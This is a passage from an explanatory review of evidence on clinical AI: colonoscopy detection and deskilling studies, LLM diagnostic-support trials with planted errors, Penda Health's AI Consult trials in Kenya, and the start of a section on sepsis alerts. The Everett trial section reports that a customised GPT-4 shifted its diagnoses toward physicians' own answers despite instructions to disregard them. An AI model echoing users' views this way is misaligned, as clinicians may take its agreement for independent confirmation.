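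Other trials have also found no gain in adenoma detection. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes one that randomised patients in 2023–2025 and found almost identical adenoma detection with and without AI. AI helped endoscopists find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and are harder to see (9.0% of patients against 6.0%). In *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, expert endoscopists examined each of 240 patients twice in succession, so that the second examination could reveal what the first had missed. They missed 21.3% of adenomas with AI and 18.1% without, a difference compatible with no effect.

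Not every routine study is negative, however. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* followed a family doctor and two surgeons at a rural US medical centre. Their combined detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the centre introduced AI.

| Source and setting | Adenoma detection with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis in Zhou: 44 randomised trials | 44.7% | 36.7% |
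| Stanford unit in Zhou: routine use | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| Lux and colleagues: randomised, private practices | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Trial in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*: randomised | 54.7% | 53.9% |
| Japanese community hospital cited by Lux and colleagues: randomised | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| *A retrospective cohort study*: rural centre, before and after | 35.8% | 30.1% |

### Why the gains differ

Endoscopists who already find most adenomas have little to gain from AI. In the German trial, the four endoscopists with the lowest unaided detection rates improved by 5.9 points with AI, compared with 0.9 points for the rest, although the groups were too small to establish a difference.

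But a high starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because unaided detection was higher in the pooled trials than in the German practices, and AI still helped in the trials. Lux and colleagues describe multicentre trials in Europe and the United States in which endoscopists found adenomas in 40–45% of patients without AI and in another 4 to 14.5% with it. The starting rate also depends on the patients. A doctor who sees many people with a positive stool test will find adenomas more often than an equally skilled colleague who sees healthy people at their first screening.

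How much endoscopists benefit from AI may depend more on their experience than on their starting detection rate. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be determined without a pathologist. With AI, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had started with the higher rate, and went from 28.3% to 26.7% among the six experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less willing to use a tool meant to improve their performance, and some endoscopists find the program's sound signal disturbing.

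Trial conditions could also increase the measured benefit. Endoscopists can usually see whether the AI is on, and those who believe in it may search harder when it is. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists took longer and found more adenomas when they knew someone was timing them. But being observed should raise detection in both groups of a trial, so it can explain a larger benefit only if endoscopists try harder in the AI group.

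In the German trial, the median inspection (withdrawal) time was 7.5 minutes with AI and 7.6 without, and there was no clear gain in detection. In Norway, both experienced and inexperienced endoscopists took longer during the AI phase, so some of the gain among the inexperienced doctors may have come from looking for longer. However, the experienced doctors did not find more polyps.

Many of the earlier trials took place at a single centre, often an academic hospital whose staff may have been keen to test AI. Fewer patients also came for screening, under 40% in two European trials that Lux and colleagues examined, compared with about 94% in the German practices, where screening included follow-up after earlier polyps.

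There is also a more troubling possibility, which is that endoscopists in the control groups had become worse at working without AI.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a randomised trial. After that, the date of a patient's appointment determined whether the colonoscopy included AI, and the equipment switched it on or off automatically. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to AI.

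The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| Period | AI during the examination | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate. The endoscopists also did slightly worse with AI than they had on their own before it was introduced, although chance could explain that difference.

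The rate fell at all four centres, most steeply at the centres where it had been highest. At one, where endoscopists had found adenomas in 39.7% of patients, it fell by 12.1 percentage points. The rate for the 14 male endoscopists fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance, while the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If everyone had kept their group's earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. The five women account for about 26 of those, although they performed only about a quarter of the unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the steep falls at the best centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

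It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed about the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. The missed growths may have been mostly small, but the study found too few advanced adenomas and cancers to rule out a drop in their detection.

### Other explanations for the fall

Every centre introduced AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection.

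Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the endoscopists or left them less time. However, the count excludes screening colonoscopies, which had stopped, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less.

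The change in patients is a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than patients doctors had considered more urgent. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust properly for the reason for the examination because it was unknown for 35% of patients before AI was introduced and 40% after.

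The figures fit this explanation well. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same program raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. When endoscopists used AI on the later patients, they found adenomas in 25.3% of them. With a 20% boost from the AI, the expected rate without it would be about 21%, even if the endoscopists' skills hadn't changed. The actual rate was 22.4%. However, a decline in skill that the AI partly made up for would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to have patients from the same waiting lists examined by endoscopists who had never used AI.

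Zhou adds that the study did not record withdrawal times, so hurried examinations could explain the fall. Zhou also says it is unclear whether every later patient examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may instead have changed their habits. An endoscopist who gets used to the boxes may search less actively without them. In an eye-tracking experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was on. This gives the idea some support, but the experiment measured behaviour with AI, not without it as in the Polish study.

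A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offers a more benign interpretation. Doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining or judging what a growth is. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. But if endoscopists had gained from this shift in attention, their detection rate with AI should have exceeded their original unaided rate, and in Poland it did not. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and say the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

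### Control groups that have used AI

If the fall was real, some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI. In the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests that unaided colonoscopy in those trials may differ from ordinary unaided colonoscopy, because the endoscopists had been using AI.

A Polish trial run entirely after AI arrived would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and reported a gain of about 3 points. But the AI-assisted rate was about 3 points lower than the endoscopists' own rate before AI arrived. If the rate in every control group in the pooled trials had fallen by 6 points, that would account for three-quarters of their 8-point gain.

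This is an upper limit, and the real effect is most likely much smaller. Zhou points out that nobody can apply the effect to the earlier trials without checking whether their control endoscopists had used AI. The German trial also counts against a large effect. The same ten doctors worked with and without AI for a year, which should have lowered their unaided detection and made AI look better than it was. Yet their adenoma detection rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher with AI.

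Researchers could test the idea using data from completed trials. If alternating between working with and without AI harms unaided performance, detection in the control group should decline during the trial, provided the endoscopists were new to AI at the start. Comparisons with a period before AI was introduced avoid the problem, and one of them, at the rural centre, still found a gain of almost 6 points. But in these comparisons, as in the Polish study, a change in patients or working methods can look like an effect of AI.

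### Three years at a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) looked for a decline over a much longer period. From January 2021 to December 2023, one Japanese centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 endoscopists. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 2,356 colonoscopies in each group.

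They drew a learning curve for the endoscopists using cumulative summation, a running total that goes up or down depending on whether each examination is better or worse than expected. A lasting change in performance changes the curve's slope. They drew separate curves for endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced and for those who had found them in a smaller share.

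Both high and low detectors improved when they used AI. In the rooms without it, the high detectors continued to improve, and the low detectors showed no significant change.

The results are hard to reconcile with those of the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which detection without AI fell most at the centres with the highest detection rates. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included only experienced ones.

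The two studies measure different things, however. The Polish researchers compared average detection before and after AI arrived, while the Japanese researchers followed how performance changed over three years. Doctors improve with practice over that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI, and the Japanese study had no comparison group that never used AI. But the Japanese hospital compared AI and non-AI rooms throughout, and had no reported change in its patients like the one in Poland. According to the editorial, the Japanese team also included developers of the AI system. Such a team may train its colleagues unusually well, and it has an interest in a reassuring result.

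*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The invasive cancer rate there was more than double that in the AI rooms (p = 0.001). The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to tiny growths that matter little.

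The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bias in which patients went to each room. Invasive cancers are usually much easier to see than small polyps, so it seems unlikely that boxes on a screen made experienced doctors overlook half of them. Staff may have sent more patients with worrying symptoms to the rooms without AI, and matching can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded.

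Randomised trials are a better test, but their results are mixed. In the German trial, endoscopists found 29 advanced adenomas with AI and 41 without. In the trial described in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, they found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients when they used AI and 7.6% when they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The much larger pooled analysis found slightly more advanced growths with AI, so AI is unlikely to reduce their detection in general. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a higher adenoma detection rate protects patients only if the additional adenomas would have caused harm. The American Gastroenterological Association used the pooled results for its 2025 guideline but made no recommendation on AI, because there was so little evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths.

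### After the AI is removed

The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues is the closest thing to a follow-up of the Polish study, and Mori co-wrote both. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
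| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists seem to have kept part of their gain, but the three who had started with the lowest rates performed the fewest colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed the group's average up. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced endoscopists, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's ratio of 0.70, calculated in a similar way, lies outside both intervals. The Norwegian results therefore make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, at least among experienced endoscopists and for polyps of 5 mm or more. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland might suggest a loss confined to smaller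 polyps, which this measure could have missed.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. If the Polish doctors had come to depend on the AI's boxes, they may have searched less actively when the boxes were off, and this habit may disappear once AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits better than it would fit a true loss of skill. Such a habit would still matter in a hospital that has AI in only some rooms or whose system occasionally fails.

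The results for less experienced doctors need more caution. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI was removed. The patients the group saw in that period were older, which makes polyps more likely, and the odds ratio does not correct for this. The endoscopists had also gained many months of practice since the study began. Either change could have hidden a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, found that such doctors detect more adenomas with AI, and it identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for future research. The Norwegian study can't settle that question for beginners either, because all its participants had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before joining. Nobody has yet shown how well endoscopists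 perform without AI if they have used it since their first colonoscopy.

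## Do results from written cases hold when language models enter the clinic?

The programs used in breast screening and colonoscopy each do one narrow job. A large language model (LLM), such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, can answer a written question about almost any patient. Researchers have mostly used written cases to study how doctors work with LLMs, but a network of clinics in Kenya has tested one during ordinary consultations, first in a quality-improvement study and then in a randomised trial.

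### Diagnosing written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that 75% of the diagnoses were right.

Physicians with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than physicians without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them, either because they asked the model poor questions or because they rejected good answers.

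In 2025, Goh's group published a second trial, which tested GPT-4 on patient-care tasks such as deciding how to manage a case as new information arrived. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians' performance improved modestly.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial but customised GPT-4 to work alongside a physician. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, completed up to six cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and saw the AI's analysis. The system could also compare the physician's analysis with the AI's and briefly critique each diagnosis.

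Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of physicians who used it. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The 75% baseline needs some caution because it comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis. Some of their improvement could come from taking a second look at the case. They also knew that help was coming, which can make people less thorough at first, as the eye-tracking study described by Kunar suggests. Everett and colleagues credit the customised system with the gains that the 2024 trial did not find, but no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and their participants had more experience with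 generative AI (only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

The AI's diagnoses also tended to match the physicians'. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three initial diagnoses with the AI's list in 58 cases. All three appeared on the list in 48% of cases when the AI was given the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it was not. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard those answers.

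The judge-advisor method assumes that the advice doesn't depend on the clinician's first answer. That assumption fails if an LLM shifts its advice towards that answer. The LLM may then appear to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis, and researchers may record agreement where an independent adviser would have disagreed.

### Errors planted in the advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan to test whether physicians follow wrong advice from ChatGPT when they are free to ignore it, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using LLMs and checking their output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. The researchers offered half of them GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with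 errors inserted in three of the six cases.

Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice. But as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so not all of the difference is harm from the errors.

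Bad advice still misled physicians after training, but the trial can't show whether training helped, because everyone had received it. A later experiment, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings instead. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other LLMs from different model families.

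The warnings raised scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may work less well against errors that a model makes on its own, because different LLMs may share the same misconceptions but are unlikely to share an error that a researcher inserted.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and complete an internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers an LLM that commented on a patient's record when they clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored feedback that was correct and useful.

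Penda therefore redesigned the tool, which it calls AI Consult, to run automatically. Each time an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviews what the officer has entered so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

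*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each clinic access to the new version. For the others, the AI ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which ones they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians then used the records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had used AI.

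During the first month, officers received training but little encouragement to act on the alerts. Penda found that officers with AI left almost as many problems unresolved as officers without it. From March, colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and managers told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how that compared with their peers.

| | First month | Main period from March |
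|---|---|---|
| Fewer diagnostic errors with AI | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Fewer treatment errors with AI | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |
| Visits ending with an unresolved red alert, AI group | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits that would have ended that way, no AI | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets overlap, so chance could explain part of the difference between the two periods. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly larger in the first month. The fall in unresolved alerts is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but it can't be credited to coaching alone, because during the first month Penda also revised the alerts and rewrote slow software to bring the average response time under three seconds.

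An experiment with written cases could not have predicted this change. The officers and the underlying model stayed the same, and much of what changed was the software's speed and how managers encouraged people to use it. Before the redesign, for example, Penda considered running the AI only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable reversing it.

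Officers with AI also started to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, which is plausible, and officers described the tool as educational in a survey. But some may have learned what to write to avoid red alerts. Missing vital signs triggered one, for instance, so an officer could avoid it by recording measurements that had previously gone unrecorded.

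The same uncertainty affects the error rates, because the raters saw only the written record. Officers with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 in the other group. More complete notes could easily explain part of the 32% reduction in history-taking errors. They are less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions that raters also found. Pairs of raters agreed only fairly well on whether a visit contained an error, but such inconsistency would usually hide a difference rather than create one.

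OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study found no clear benefit for patients. In a call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult. The officers treated 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Nobody received extra incentives to use the AI.

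The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or experienced a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

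Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the AI and control groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the control group, while Pipeline accounted for 1.9% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that make up a larger share of the AI group than of the control group, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group can have a higher overall failure rate even if AI reduces failures at every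 clinic.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with AI. The combined rate is higher with AI only because most of the AI patients attended Clinic B, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis avoids this distortion by mainly comparing patients at the same clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, since one officer with unusually many failures can shift the raw total.

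The adjusted result is therefore more informative than the raw percentages, but it isn't good evidence that AI prevented treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. Their statistical model pulls the estimates for individual clinics towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Better records, similar outcomes

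Expert physicians who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits from the trial rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. This is consistent with the quality-improvement study. It is harder to explain why the improvement did not lead to clearly better outcomes.

One reason is that most of these errors don't cause a treatment failure within two weeks. Judging from the figures in the quality-improvement study, raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI. Treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial's control group, though the two studies used different measures and patients. Many people in primary care have infections that clear up even with imperfect treatment.

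The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues based its size on the assumption that AI would halve the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If every failure came from a visit with a treatment error, and AI prevented 13% of those errors, serious and minor alike, failures would fall by 13%, or 2.6 per 1,000 patients. Detecting that reduction reliably would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for differences between officers. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which includes a benefit of this size.

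Alternatively, AI may have improved the records more than the care. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the notes without treating the patient differently. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, tested before giving malaria drugs, or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition. However, some of these groups were small, with only 315 patients in the comparison of antibiotic use for fever.

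Spending data suggest that prescriptions did change a little. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the AI group, more than the $0.04 per patient spent on running the model. Officers may have chosen cheaper drugs, since the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics hardly differed between the groups. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

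Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of care quality, because patients who don't get the medicine they want may return. In the quality-improvement study, 12.3% of patients sought care outside Penda when raters judged their medications appropriate, compared with 7.9% when raters judged them inappropriate. An officer who follows the AI's advice and refuses an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore prompt a return visit. The physicians who reviewed such visits in the trial could exclude those unrelated to the original problem, but a patient whose cough had not cleared up could still count as a treatment failure.

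Many officers in the control group had probably used AI before. The first version of AI Consult had been available since 2024, and about half the officers in the quality-improvement study had used the second version until four days before the trial. If they had learned to avoid errors that triggered alerts, their control patients may have benefited too. The trial would then underestimate the AI's benefit, whereas in colonoscopy the concern was that earlier use of AI had exaggerated it.

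### Sound alerts that officers did not follow

The trial's best evidence on reliance comes from an expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the AI's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (91.8% combined). It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The panel then judged whether officers had followed the advice and whether their response was justified.

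| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |

Officers completely ignored between 16% and 25% of the 918 sound alerts, depending on how many of the ignored alerts were unsound. They fully followed at most 21% of the sound alerts. The most common response was to follow part of the advice, which Sivaraman and colleagues say the usual measures of reliance overlook. The panel considered 85% of these partial responses unjustified, so it seems to have thought that officers usually left out something important.

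Some of those officers may have had good reasons that the panel could not see. A drug may have been out of stock, or a patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. During the quality-improvement study, one officer complained that the AI objected to an injection even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Other officers wrote their notes late, so an alert could appear after the patient had collected the medication, and the officer might ignore it even if they trusted it. The panel had also just read the AI's advice, which may have made its members more critical of officers who chose something else.

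These results can be reconciled with the experiment in Pakistan, where physicians followed advice that they should have rejected. That experiment put errors in the advice for half the cases, whereas at Penda, sound alerts outnumbered those that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate by 22 to 1. Even if officers were equally likely to reject a sound alert and to accept an unsafe one, they would reject far more sound alerts than they accepted unsafe ones.

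The results also don't show that officers resist bad advice. The panel judged that officers fully followed 15 alerts when they should not have. If all 15 were among the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, officers fully followed 36% of the bad alerts, a higher rate than for alerts overall. Some of the 15 may have been neutral, and 42 alerts are too few for a precise rate. Still, when the AI is wrong, officers at Penda could over-rely on it as often as participants in an experiment do, yet this could cause little harm overall because bad alerts are rare.

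A review of red alerts also misses cases where the program fails to flag a real problem, which caused the most trouble in breast screening. In the quality-improvement study, raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. The colour clearly helps to predict errors, but many visits that ended with a green tick still had them.

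It isn't known whether the tick made officers check less carefully. Penda could investigate this using the alerts it recorded but didn't show to officers without AI. Among visits where the AI's first response was green, more errors by officers who could see the tick would suggest over-reliance. The comparison would have to use first responses because officers with AI could turn later ones green by correcting a problem.

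Another live trial looked for signs that doctors were copying an LLM. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that assisted with patients' moves from primary to specialist care. The researchers trained software to distinguish notes by physicians whose patients had used PreA from notes by other physicians, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

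The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output, but it doesn't show that physicians used the output well. Physicians who ignored PreA completely would also have written notes like everyone else's, and ignoring it would be under-reliance if its advice was good.

### Other clinics and newer models

Penda may be an unusually hard place to show a benefit. It is a private urban network that already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so they may have made fewer errors than staff elsewhere. The AI might help more in a rural public clinic with less supervision, but such a clinic may lack the staff to coach officers or the technology to run the tool quickly. The trial also followed patients for only 14 days, which is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes correctly.

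Safety remains uncertain for a similar reason. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, all hospital admissions or deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the AI. But with so few events, the trial could have missed a rare harm. AI can also fail to protect patients even when its advice is good. During the first month of the quality-improvement study, the AI issued several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen who later died. The alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

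Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because LLMs change quickly. Their trial and the experiment in Pakistan used GPT-4o, while the experiment with warnings used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly because it was fast enough to respond while the officer was still with the patient. A newer model that reasons better but takes longer might score higher on written cases but be less useful in a consultation.

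A more accurate model could not improve most red alerts by much, because only 8% of those in the trial were neutral or unsound. It could help more by finding errors in visits that GPT-4o marked green, or by giving advice that fits the drugs and tests the clinic has. But if officers still left four out of five sound red alerts at least partly unresolved, much of the improvement would not reach patients.

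## What happens when the AI sends alerts across hospital wards?

In breast screening, colonoscopy and the Kenyan consultations, clinicians were already working on the patient's case when the AI's advice appeared. Hospital prediction tools run in the background on every patient and alert staff who may be busy with someone else. Most of the evidence on these tools concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

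### From score to response

The most widely used sepsis prediction tool in the United States comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's second version. Every 15 minutes, this version uses 66 features of the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but the score is not a probability. Each health system chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a patient's score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more cases of sepsis but causes more false alerts.

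Other tools use simple rules. SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals published in 2025 as *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA). qSOFA checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and any two of these triggered an alert. It doesn't use machine learning, so SCREEN is evidence about alerts in general rather than about AI.

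The recipients also vary. In SCREEN, according to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their response. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows an icon in the clinician's patient list. The clinician can open it and record whether the patient has sepsis. At the hospital studied in *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, nurses complete the screen, notify the physician and start blood tests, but only a physician can order antibiotics.

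Hospitals can record whether someone acknowledged an alert, agreed with it or treated the patient. Like other routine records, these don't show whether clinicians relied on the AI, since a doctor who confirms an alert may already have suspected sepsis.

### An intensive care experiment

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians decided on treatment for four patients with sepsis, using data from real records. For three of the four, the clinicians saw advice from a model trained on data from past patients to identify which treatments were associated with survival. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendations differed from what most clinicians had done.

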